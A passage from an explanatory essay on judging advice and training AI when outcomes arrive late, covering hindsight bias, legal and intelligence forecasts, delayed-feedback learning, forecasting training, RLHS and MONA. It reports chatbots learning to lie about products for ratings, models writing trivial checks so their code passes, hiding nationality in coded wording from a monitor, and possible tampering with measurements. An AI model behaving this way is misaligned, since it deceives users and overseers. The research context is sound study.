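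Blinded reviewers also can't discover that the whole profession is wrong about a risk. Before the CAST trial, most reviewers would presumably have approved of the heart drugs that it found to raise the death rate. A hospital can keep some of the benefit of both blinded and unblinded review by having the reviewer record a grade before seeing the outcome, then explain any change made afterward.

Deleting the result from a file doesn't always hide it. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) studied the records used to test AI diagnosis. Doctors often wrote these records after they knew the answer. The researchers gave four language models several versions of the same 1,053 emergency cases and asked them to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

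| What the models read | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction of what was on record at arrival | 25.4% |
| Summary that a language model wrote from the later record | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version lowered all the scores but left the gaps unchanged. Some of the clues were in which symptoms the doctor chose to record. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient had a blocked intestine has a reason to mention whether the patient was passing gas. A simple word-counting program that read only the discharge histories identified the diagnosis in 55.9% of cases, compared with 40.0% for a program that read all the real examination results.

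Zhu and colleagues call the gaps an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the arrival records left out the doctor's first conversation with the patient, and that conversation could legitimately have revealed some of the same symptoms. Still, a panel that wants to judge a decision blind should use notes time-stamped before the decision rather than a discharge summary.

### The case within a case

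A client who sues a lawyer for bad advice must show that the advice fell below the standard of a reasonably competent lawyer. Courts judge this by what the lawyer knew or should have known at the time. The client must also show that competent advice would have led to a better result, so a negligent lawyer may owe nothing if the client would have lost anyway.

Courts often settle what would have happened by trying the original dispute inside the malpractice trial, which lawyers call the case within a case. Suppose a delivery van injures a cyclist, whose lawyer then misses the deadline for suing the delivery company. In the malpractice trial, the cyclist presents the evidence about the crash, the lawyer has to argue that the former client's case was weak, and the court decides what a reasonable judge or jury would have awarded.

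Courts differ in what they do with the answer. Suppose the cyclist had a 40% chance of winning 100,000. American courts generally ask whether the client would more likely than not have won, so the cyclist gets nothing. English courts often compensate the client for the lost chance, which is worth 40,000 here. If the chance was 60%, the cyclist gets the full 100,000 under the American rule and 60,000 under the English one. A reviewer who grades many pieces of advice should prefer the English rule, because under the American one a lawyer who ruined a hundred claims with a 40% chance each would be found to have caused no loss, although about forty of those clients would have won.

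The method works best when the event that never happened is a trial, because courts know how to hold one. It is much weaker when a lawyer drafted a bad contract, since the court then has to guess what the other side would have agreed to. Witnesses also forget, and the delivery company has little reason to help. Few reviews of other kinds of advice try as hard to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and doing so for a single case takes a second trial.

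### Lawyers' forecasts and rejected offers

Graders can check more legal advice if they test the forecasts behind it. For *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers to choose a case heading for trial, state the minimum result they aimed for, and estimate their chance of achieving it. The researchers then compared these forecasts with the cases' results. Lawyers who were 86% to 100% confident reached their goals only 70% of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Lawyers with more years in practice weren't better calibrated, as Charles Sturt University's *Lawyer confidence is no reliable predictor of case outcome* reports. Asking some of the lawyers to list reasons they might fall short didn't improve their calibration either.

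The lawyers set their own goals, which makes it hard to compare their skill. A lawyer who aims low can reach the goal every time and still serve clients badly. The study is therefore poor evidence about which lawyer to hire, though it is good evidence about whether clients should believe a lawyer who says a result is almost certain.

When a plaintiff turns down a $300,000 settlement offer and goes to trial, a grader knows both what the plaintiff got and what they would have got by accepting, which is unusual. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) studied 2,054 cases in which both sides had rejected an offer and gone on to arbitration or trial. According to a summary by Trueman, a mediator, plaintiffs did worse than the offer almost 60% of the time, at a cost of about $40,000 each time, and defendants did worse about 25% of the time, at a cost of about $1.1 million each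 time.

Counting these as errors is a form of outcome bias. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning $1 million, and nothing otherwise, gains $100,000 on average by refusing a $300,000 offer, but ends up worse off six times in ten. The study's figures suggest that plaintiffs as a group gained by refusing. About 60% of them lost an average of about $40,000 by doing so, or $24,000 when averaged over all cases. In the quarter of cases where defendants erred, plaintiffs received on average at least $1.1 million more than the offer they had refused, or at least $275,000 when averaged over all cases. These figures leave out legal costs, and a few very large verdicts may account for most of the gain. A plaintiff who can't afford to lose may still be right to settle. Trueman adds that some lawyers define success in ways other than money and would take the same cases to trial again.

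The sample also leaves out every case that settled, and most cases settle. Suppose 1,000 plaintiffs can each expect $100,000 at trial, less $20,000 in costs, and each gets an offer of $90,000. Eight hundred have lawyers who value the case correctly, and they accept. The other 200 have lawyers who expect $150,000, and they refuse. A researcher who studies only the trials will find that every lawyer in the sample overestimated the case, although four in five lawyers valued their cases correctly. Kiser and colleagues therefore show how often refusing an offer turned out badly, but not how well lawyers advise their clients in general. They also can't detect lawyers who tell clients to accept too little, because those cases have no verdict. The lending company had the same selective labels problem with the applicants it refused.

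### Forecasts in intelligence reports

Governments can rarely run a strategy twice, and reviewers of a strategic failure know how it ended. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." One remedy is to grade every forecast an agency made, including those nobody had a reason to investigate.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, graded 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against later outcomes. Mandel gives some examples in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine. In one, analysts wrote that it was very unlikely, which they equated with a 1 in 10 chance, that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months. In another, they thought it almost certain (9 in 10) that distrust would keep a country and an armed group from forming a stronger alliance.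 The war forecast is fairly easy to grade. The alliance forecast, at least as the magazine printed it, has no deadline and doesn't define a stronger alliance, so a grader has to set the resolution criteria afterwards, when hindsight can influence them.

Mandel and Barnes found that the analysts were well calibrated and very good at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Senior analysts separated them better than junior ones. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and again found that the analysts forecast well. They were somewhat underconfident, meaning that their probabilities should have been closer to 0% or 100%. The study found no evidence that the analysts did well mainly because the topics were easy.

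But the researchers could convert only 2,013 of those forecasts into probabilities, because the wording of the other 1,609 (44%) didn't indicate one. A statement that a ceasefire "could" collapse, for example, is consistent with any outcome. If analysts tend to be vague when they are unsure, grading only the convertible forecasts makes them look more skilful than they are.

### Reviewing an AI adviser

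AI advice is in some ways easier to review than human advice. A surgeon decides partly on things that never reach the file, such as how a patient looked. A developer can store everything that an AI system received, including its standing instructions, the conversation and any documents it retrieved. The reviewer then relies much less on a bad result to infer what the adviser knew, so hiding the result from the reviewer loses less information. Stored inputs don't show what the user left out, though, and the reviewer should still consider whether the system ought to have asked for it.

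*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI systems, shows how to check whether an answer used information from after the decision. The researchers labelled each piece of evidence with a random four-character code and released the evidence in steps. A system that cites a code before its release can't have guessed it. Reviewers judged the care, while a separate check that had access to later evidence covered only invented or premature claims. When systems received the complete record at once, 28% of the failures that the audit marked were claims unsupported by the evidence at that point, compared with 15% when the evidence arrived in steps. Testing an AI adviser on complete old files therefore doesn't reproduce the conditions in which a hospital would use it.

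A reviewer can also ask an AI system the same question many times. Each fresh copy of the model answers without access to the earlier attempts, whereas a surgeon who gets the same case twice will remember it. Suppose the original answer recommended a safe drug, but 12 of 100 repeated answers recommend a dangerous one. The patient was lucky to get a safe recommendation, and the system deserves a worse grade than that one answer suggests. With 100 repeats, the true rate of dangerous answers could plausibly be from 7% to 20%, so a reviewer who wants to compare two similar systems needs more repeats.

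Other models and human experts can answer the same stored question, and a reviewer can compare all the answers without knowing who wrote them or what happened to the patient. This is a fairer comparison than most reviews of human advisers allow, because everyone starts from the same information. It still doesn't show what would have happened under different advice. A newer model may also have learned in training how a well-known case ended, as it may in a backtest. The reviewer can repeat the old model's part of the comparison only if the developer keeps that model running.

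### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so developers will want language models to do it. But knowing the outcome can distort a model's judgement too. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 paper in which Almeida and colleagues repeated an experiment on legal responsibility and found much larger hindsight effects in language models than in people.

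Newer models did better on a simpler task. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible results. Models estimated the probability of each result. In separate sessions, they learned a result and had to set it aside before answering. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated that result as slightly less likely than they had without knowing it, the opposite of hindsight bias. Without the instruction to set the result aside, Claude Sonnet 5.5's ratings were 3.93 percentage points higher. The models may be overcorrecting, but Jhang doesn't establish why they lowered their ratings. A one-line situation is also much simpler than a hospital file in which the result affects the meaning of dozens of details.

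Nakayashiki tested for something closer to outcome bias. In each of 256 invented tasks, an AI agent could use either of two tools, and a log showed which was more reliable. In one task, one tool had worked in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other in 145. After a run in which the better tool failed by chance, a model wrote a lesson. A fresh copy of the model then read the lesson and the log, and chose a tool. Across 11 models, the copies chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead.

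Results varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after such a failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time. Some of the switching may have been reasonable, because when the log had no information on whether failures were independent, one failure might mean that the tool had broken. The effect was 18.1 percentage points in that case. It was 4.2 points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, which made switching clearly a mistake.

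The wording of the task probably contributed. After a failure, the model was instructed to work out why the run had failed, which assumes that something was wrong with it. When Nakayashiki added a note to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, the rate of bad choices fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% with neutral instructions that were the same after successes and failures and included an explicit option to change nothing. A hospital that opens a review only after a patient is harmed, and begins by asking what went wrong, may encourage the same mistake in its reviewers.

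Withholding the result from a reviewing model is safer than asking the model to disregard it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) draws the same distinction for other kinds of bias. If the model has to see results, its developer can easily repeat the anaesthetists' experiment on it by giving separate copies the same file with a temporary injury, a permanent injury or no injury, and comparing the grades. Any consistent difference shows how much of a grade depends on the result instead of the advice.

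## Training AI on outcomes that arrive late

Training a system on outcome grades takes far more grades than choosing between finished systems. Most of the methods below use reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Software can score the answer to a maths problem in seconds. But if an AI system gives 100,000 pieces of advice a day and each outcome takes 90 days to arrive, the system will have given nine million answers before the first score comes in, and it may have repeated the same mistake in all of them.

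### What delay costs a learner

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much a delay can cost. They measure the cost as regret, which over *n* answers is

regret = total reward of the best fixed strategy − total reward of the learner

A learner's regret is the number of points by which it falls short of the best fixed strategy, which is the one in an agreed set that would have earned the most. If the best strategy was always recommending surgery, which would have earned 800 points, and the learner earned 700, its regret is 100. When a learning method works, total regret grows more slowly than the number of answers, so the average regret per answer shrinks towards zero.

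The cost of delay depends on how the outcomes arise. In a stochastic problem, each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, like the results of one drug in similar patients. In an adversarial problem nobody assumes this, and the outcomes may change in whatever way hurts the learner most. Let *R*₀(*n*) be the most regret the method can have without delay, and let *G* be the largest number of answers that are awaiting their outcomes at any one time. With delay, the expected regret is at most

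stochastic problem: *R*₀(*n*) + a constant × *G*

adversarial problem: (1 + *G*) × *R*₀(*n* / (1 + *G*))

In the example, *G* is nine million. The table assumes a typical *R*₀(*n*) of √*n*, a constant of 1, and a score between 0 and 1 point for each answer.

| | Regret after one year | Regret after ten years | Per answer after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 6,000 | 19,000 | 0.00005 |
| 90-day delay, stochastic | 9.0 million | 9.0 million | 0.02 |
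| 90-day delay, adversarial | 18 million | 57 million | 0.16 |

In the stochastic problem, the delay adds about one 90-day period of regret, because the learner answers without feedback for that long but what it then learns is still true. In the adversarial problem, the delay multiplies the limit on regret by 3,000. If the right answer changes every 90 days, for example, the learner gets no feedback on a period until the period is over. It therefore repeats each mistake nine million times and has only about 40 chances to learn in ten years.

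These are worst-case limits, not predictions. When the learner sees only the result of the answer it gave, as with most advice, Joulani and colleagues don't know whether the adversarial limit could be lower. Real problems also fall between the two cases. Patients' responses to a drug change little over a few months, so late results about dosage are still mostly useful. Late results about fraud may be useless, because fraudsters change their methods once banks detect them.

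The average delay matters much more than how much the delay varies. If the delays are random and independent with an average of 90 days, the expected peak backlog over ten years is at most about 9.03 million answers. The adversarial limit also requires that the delay not depend on the answer, which would be false if bad advice took longer than good advice to show its effects.

Late outcomes are also a problem because developers keep changing their language models while they wait. A score that arrives after 90 days shows how to improve the model that gave the answer, but that correction may no longer suit the model if the developer has updated it every day since.

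### Questions about a past the model hasn't seen

One way round the delay is to train on events that have already happened but that the model doesn't know about. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, did this with Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a past date and collect news published up to then. Software writes a yes-or-no question about what will happen next, and the model sees only the question and the earlier news.
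2. The model reasons about the question four separate times and gives a probability each time.
3. A resolver, which is a different language model that training never changes, reads later news and decides what happened. It doesn't see the forecasts, so the model in training can't influence its decision.
4. Software gives each attempt a log score, subtracts the average of the four, and makes the reasoning behind the above-average attempts more likely.

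Subtracting the average score removes much of the luck. A surprising event lowers all four scores, but the model should change only if one line of reasoning did better than another. Suppose the four attempts give 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows each attempt's score after the subtraction.

| Forecast | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
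| 0.5 | −0.28 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| 0.6 | −0.09 | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| 0.7 | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| 0.9 | +0.31 | −1.02 | −0.09 |

If the event happens, training on that one outcome favours an overconfident forecast of 0.9 over a forecast of 0.7. Over many such questions, 0.7 scores best, because the heavy penalties for 0.9 when events don't happen outweigh its gains when they do. A single outcome is as poor a basis for training a model as for grading one, so Turtel and colleagues trained on 5,120 questions.

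They then tested the model on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. Training improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. Its calibration error, measured here as the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.218 to 0.104. The trained model beat an untrained Qwen model seven times its size, whose Brier score was 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained 32B model improved the score only slightly, to 0.239, so the gain from training didn't come from averaging away random errors.

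However, the untrained model's Brier score was hardly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, and its log score was worse (−0.721 against −0.693). Some of the improvement may have come from learning that most things people ask about don't happen. If 23% of the 293 questions had resolved Yes, a forecaster who said 23% every time would have matched the trained model's Brier score. Turtel and colleagues compared the model with other models but not with a constant forecast like this.

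Another experiment did make that comparison. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 resolved questions. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, always answering with the previous tournament's rate of Yes answers scored 22.3. The model scored 38.6 before training and 45.8 afterwards, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Training on outcomes can therefore improve a forecaster that already does much better than the base rate. Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, probably because the penalty for one confident mistake is unlimited under the log score but at most 1 under the Brier score.

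Both experiments avoid the lag, which works only when the lag is shorter than the time since the model's knowledge ends. Turtel and colleagues' questions resolved within days or weeks. To train on ten-year outcomes in the same way, a developer in 2026 would need a capable model that knew nothing after 2016, and almost all the text that makes today's models capable was written after 2016 or is mixed with text that was.

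A developer could instead reward a model for predicting market prices, which move long before an event resolves. The price then serves as a surrogate outcome, but the model can learn traders' mistakes along with their knowledge. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* reports that training on Polymarket prices was more stable, because prices are less random than outcomes, but that it introduced limits and biases. The author switched to real resolutions and got much larger improvements.

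### From yes or no to open answers

A model that reasons badly about a yes-or-no question still has a good chance of being right, and when it is, training reinforces the bad reasoning. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by asking questions that are hard to get right by luck, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.

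The training questions came from about 248,000 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025. One language model wrote three questions per article, with answers taken from the text, and another discarded those that were unclear or that the article didn't settle. More than 40% of the remaining questions contained their own answer, so the second model rewrote or removed them. This left 52,183 of the 745,000 questions. Training on 10,000 filtered questions improved a model's forecasting, while training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse.

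For each question, the model gives an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right. A version of the Brier score for such answers, where higher is better, is

score = 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right, and −*q*² if it is wrong

This score encourages honest probabilities but gives a model little reason to attempt a hard question. Suppose its best guess has a 10% chance of being right. If it says so, its expected score is 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01, hardly more than the zero it gets for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for a correct answer. This raises the expected reward for the guess to 0.11, and an honest *q* still earns the highest expected reward because the extra point doesn't depend on *q*. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Rewarding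 only correct answers gave the model no reason to state its confidence honestly, and its probabilities became worse than useless.

The team trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and tested it on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, taken from newspapers it hadn't trained on. It got a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times its size, and gave more correct answers than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, though some other large models answered more questions correctly. All the models did gradually worse on questions about later months. Training on open questions alone didn't improve results on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the final training also included 2,000 questions of that kind.

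This evidence is cleaner than the *Future-as-Label* results because of its test dates. Qwen3 has no official knowledge cutoff, and Chandak and colleagues tested it only on events after its release in April 2025. Turtel and colleagues' test questions begin in February 2025, so a few of the outcomes might have been in their model's original training data, although its poor scores before it was trained to forecast suggest that it had learned little about them.

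Chandak and colleagues also tested whether training helped on questions that run until 2028. Nobody can score these yet, so they checked whether the model's forecasts contradicted one another. They report in the main text that exploitable contradictions fell by 44%, but the detailed results in the appendix show a fall of 15%. The trained model did 46% worse on one check, which was whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 100%. This is weak evidence that training on outcomes a few months away improves forecasts about 2028.

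Because the questions come from news reports, they are also skewed towards events that happened, so the model gets little practice at predicting that, say, a vote will be postponed.

### Waiting a day for the answer

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on events that had not yet happened. At 8 p.m. each day, software gave a model 500 questions due to be settled the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84 or 85°F. The model searched the web and made its forecasts, and the software stored everything it had done. Half an hour after the next evening's round began, the software looked up the outcomes, scored the stored forecasts and updated the model.

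After eight rounds of training, three small open models all became more accurate and better calibrated. The team tested each day's version of the models on the same 500 questions on the same day, so a run of easy questions can't explain the trend. The models could search prediction markets, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to copy betting odds.

Even with a one-day lag, the software could not find the outcomes of 35.65% of questions in time and discarded those questions. Some outcomes were missing because sources were slow to publish, and others because the events had been postponed or cancelled. Discarding questions about such events teaches a model to forecast as if events happen on schedule. Keeping unresolved questions open for another week would recover many of the outcomes, but Han and colleagues leave that for future work. With a 90-day lag, the same system would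 wait three months for its first update, and eight consecutive rounds would take two years.

### Ratings after the consequences

Software can look up the outcomes of forecasts, but for most advice, developers train on ratings that people usually give at the end of a conversation, before they have acted on the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that such ratings reward a chatbot for raising false hopes. They propose showing raters what happens next before asking for a rating. A language model simulates these consequences, because real ones take too long and may hurt people.

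Suppose a customer wants an 8K television, and none of the three in the shop is 8K. If the chatbot says so, the customer leaves with nothing and rates it 3 out of 5. If the chatbot claims that one of them is 8K, the customer happily buys that television and rates the chatbot 5. Training on those ratings favours the lie. If the customer instead gives the rating after finding out that the television isn't 8K, the lie might get 1. The truthful answer would still get 3, so training would favour it.

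The general argument is that an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, which the chatbot can influence. A rating in hindsight depends on what the customer chose and how it turned out, so the chatbot can improve it only by improving the choice. Giving the customer false hope doesn't raise this rating if the choice stays the same, and lowers it if the choice gets worse. The argument holds only if the simulator works out the consequences from the facts about the product, without relying on what the chatbot said about it.

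This removes one motive for lying, but not all of them. If a customer hesitates over a television that would suit them, a chatbot that exaggerates to persuade them to buy it still earns a high rating in hindsight. Customers who buy nothing may also never learn what they missed, so a chatbot that talks people out of good purchases can avoid a low rating. The lending company had the same problem with applicants it refused.

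Liang and colleagues trained Llama models with seven or eight billion parameters in a simulated shop where a larger model played the customers. They scored each purchase using a table of the products' true features. A product that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and the cheapest suitable product scored 1. In one comparison, training on immediate ratings led to an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the purchase score averaged −0.71. With hindsight ratings, the average rating was 0.41 and the average purchase score was +0.18.

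The team then tested two of the trained models with 200 people, who asked about products, decided whether to buy, and later learned whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |
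| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A developer looking only at the first row would see little difference between a chatbot that misled people and one that helped them. The direction of the result is convincing, but its size is less certain than the very small p-values suggest. The study used only ten shopping scenarios with prepared replies, so the ten people who used the same chatbot in the same scenario could all fall for the same false claim. Participants also spent none of their own money and learned the result within minutes.

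The test was also easy because the shop's table contained the correct answer for every product, while no such table exists for back surgery or a change of career. Liang and colleagues also tried a weaker simulator, which used the chatbot's own underlying model to predict the consequences. The purchases still averaged +0.12, compared with +0.18 for the better simulator. Training can exploit a simulator's mistakes, although Liang and colleagues argue that these do little harm because the chatbot can't influence them. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a certain brand never breaks, a chatbot that recommends that brand will get excellent ratings, and more training will make it recommend the brand more often. Somebody in a shop would soon notice the returns, but a simulator's mistake about pensions might go unnoticed for decades.

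### Ninety days of buying vegetables

Advice on running a business, unlike advice on buying a television, involves hundreds of decisions, and when profits fall, it is hard to tell which of them was responsible. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) simulates a wholesale business in which an AI model buys fruit and vegetables for 90 days. If the model buys too little, restaurants receive short deliveries and order less in the following weeks. It can avoid this by paying about two and a half times the usual price for emergency supplies, which uses up cash.

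Only three of 16 leading models earned more on average than a simple fixed rule for buying. The models often identified problems without acting on them. Bansal and colleagues studied 323 simulated quarters in which short deliveries drove customers away. In 69 of them (21%), the model wrote that its own short deliveries had caused the fall in orders. It also protected all its customers within three days in only 12 of the 323 quarters (4%).

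Because the business is simulated, the researchers could also replay a quarter with one decision changed. In 50 cases, two of the models had written a note to order more stock, but they followed it in only eight. When the researchers replayed these episodes with the orders placed, the business gained between 1.3% and 2.7% of its quarterly sales.

Bansal and colleagues first tried training an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by rewarding it for restocking single items well from day to day, which raised its daily scores but lowered its 90-day results. They then trained it by having it continue from mornings in other models' recorded quarters. On a business it had never seen, the newly trained model abandoned its protection of customers 1.0 times a quarter instead of 5.8, and the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. The estimated gain in profit was $1,489 a quarter, but the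 true change could plausibly be anywhere from a drop of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700. The model still lost money on average. It now kept its promises to customers, but it still bought too little stock early in the quarter and needed expensive emergency supplies to keep those promises.

### Rewarding results or approving steps

Some researchers think developers should avoid rewarding AI systems for distant results, even when they can measure those results. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), a post by Stuhlmüller and Byun, argues that outcomes for the most important long-term questions are expensive or impossible to collect. It also argues that where developers do collect outcomes, a capable enough system will learn to make the measurements look good by any means that works, including tampering with the instruments. The post recommends supervising the process instead. For example, an AI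 business adviser would learn to make decisions that a human supervisor, with time and good tools, judged sensible beforehand, rather than whatever decisions raised later profits.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each step to raise the sum of all the rewards that follow it:

reward now + *γ* × next reward + *γ*² × the one after + …

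where *γ* is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Their method, whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces everything after the first term:

reward now + the overseer's estimate of how much this step will help later

The overseer can spend months on the estimate and consult experts or prediction markets, but must not use what happened after the step. A model trained this way can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose value the overseer can see. It gets no reward for a step whose only purpose is to set up a later trick.

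In one test, a model wrote checks for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial checks, all with the same answer, so that almost any program would pass, and it earned high reward for poor programs. With MONA, it earned less reward from its own checks but wrote much better programs. In another test, a model reviewed loan applications under a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. Ordinary training taught it to hide the applicant's nationality in coded wording and use it later, but MONA did not. In the third test, a simple grid game, ordinary training taught a program to block a camera so that it could score twice.

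These tests were built to provoke such tricks, and the two that used language models had only two steps each. They show that the method can work, but not how often ordinary training on business profits or patients' health would produce similar tricks.

An AI trained on an overseer's approval of each step can fail to learn good moves that the overseer doesn't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have marked that move down, so a program trained by approval would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback for future systems that people can't safely evaluate, but in January 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

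Training on human approval instead of outcomes may lose little when people understand the task well. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that feedback on each step of a solution gave better results than feedback on the final answer, even when the researchers judged only final answers. But a mathematician can check each line of a proof immediately, while a doctor has to wait to see how a prescription affects patients. A model trained on doctors' approval before the CAST trial would presumably have learned to recommend the heart drugs that the trial found harmful. Supporters of approval can reply that overseers learn from trials too, and would have changed their minds in 1989 when the results came out. Outcomes would then still shape the training, but through the judgment of people who understand them. Even so, overseers must not simply approve whatever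 worked for the model last time, because Farquhar and colleagues found that reward hacking can return when approval depends on the outcomes of the model's own steps.

Training on approval can also bring back the false hopes. MONA gives a model no reason to set up later tricks, but it still rewards the model for convincing the overseer that the present step is a good one. When the customer is the overseer, a chatbot can win approval by inventing an 8K television. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't solve such single-step problems. A model trained this way could also have bad plans that it picked up elsewhere in its training. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* describes a similar proposal by the writer Holden Karnofsky only as a way to avoid rewarding a system for directly dangerous behaviour.

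The objection to rewarding results is weakest for forecasts about events that are already over. The model in *Future-as-Label* could not change how those events had turned out, so it could raise its reward only by forecasting better or by benefiting from the resolver's mistakes. Live training lacks this protection if people act on the forecasts, as with the newspaper's prediction of a bank run. Training on advice also lacks it, because advice is meant to influence what happens.

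Ought concedes that training on outcomes has usually won in the history of machine learning, because it can almost always do better on any single measure. The post therefore also describes a compromise for the business adviser. The system proposes only actions of a kind that people would choose in advance, and when several look about equally good, a separate model trained on long-term results picks one. If that model has learned to favour a trick, it can use the trick only when a supervisor would also have found the action sensible. The same restriction prevents the system from recommending an excellent action that every supervisor would have rejected.

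## Advice whose failures surface after the grading

A grader who waits a year for outcomes misses every failure that takes longer to appear. This has little effect on how systems rank if they all have about the same share of slow failures. But if one system's advice tends to fail quickly and another's slowly, the missing failures can reverse their order.

### Quick failures and slow ones

Suppose two AI systems advise people on loans, and the advice fails if the person later can't make the payments. System A suggests loans with high payments from the start, so people who can't afford them soon find out. Its advice fails 10% of the time, after a month on average. System B suggests loans whose payments start low and rise later. Its advice fails 20% of the time, after five years on average.

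Assume that the delays follow an exponential distribution, which means that advice that is going to fail, but hasn't yet, is equally likely to do so in any coming month. If a share *p* of the advice eventually fails, after an average delay of *m*, a grader with a window of length *W* will record

recorded failures = *p* × (1 − e^(−*W*/*m*))

For B and a one-year window, this is 0.2 × (1 − e^(−1/5)), or 3.6%.

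| Grading window | Recorded failures, A | Recorded failures, B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as in the Nairobi trial | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| 3.5 years | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 10 years | 10.0% | 17.3% |
| No limit | 10.0% | 20.0% |

B gets the better grade with any window shorter than about three and a half years, although it eventually harms twice as many people. Real failures can be even harder to catch, because a one-year window might record none if the payments on B's loans all jump in the third year.

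A late failure is sometimes better than an early one. If the failures were heart attacks, a grader should count five more healthy years as a benefit. The comparison of A and B assumes that a default does the same damage whenever it happens.

Choosing between systems by this grade is enough to favour those whose failures appear late. Suppose a developer has 50 systems like A and 50 like B, tests each on 1,000 people for a year, and keeps the ten with the fewest failures. A typical A system has about 100 failures and a typical B system about 36, and chance rarely changes either number by more than 20, so the ten the developer keeps will almost certainly all be like B. This can happen without any deception and without the systems having any information about the grading window, and the developer may sincerely believe that B is safer.

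Training on the grade creates the same pressure. Halving the number of B's failures would lower its one-year figure from 3.6% to 1.8%. Doubling the average delay to ten years, with the same number of failures, would lower it to 1.9%, so the grade rewards postponing failures almost as much as preventing them.

### The hedge fund that usually survives

Investors have a similar problem with hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment pools. Managers commonly take 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any returns above a benchmark. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) imagine an unskilled manager, Oz, who raises $100 million and sells 111 contracts. Each contract pays its buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% chance, such as an unusually large rise in share prices, happens that year. Buyers pay the fair price of $100,000 per contract, which brings the fund to about $111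 million, enough to pay every buyer if the event happens. Oz puts the money in government bills that earn 4%.

In any given year, there is a 90% chance that the event doesn't happen and the fund ends the year with $115.5 million. If the event happens, the fund pays out nearly everything and the investors are left with about $4.5 million. Oz has a 59% chance of going five years without a crash, and can expect more than $19 million in fees over that time. The contracts gain the investors nothing on average.

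Foster and Young show that a manager can imitate almost any good record in this way. A fair bet that either multiplies the fund by 1.1 or wipes it out must succeed with probability 1/1.1, or 91%. The manager's chance of beating the benchmark by 10% a year for five years is therefore 1/1.1⁵, or 62%. For 3% a year over ten years, it is 74%. Daily reports wouldn't help investors, because the manager can make a smaller bet each day with the same overall chance of survival.

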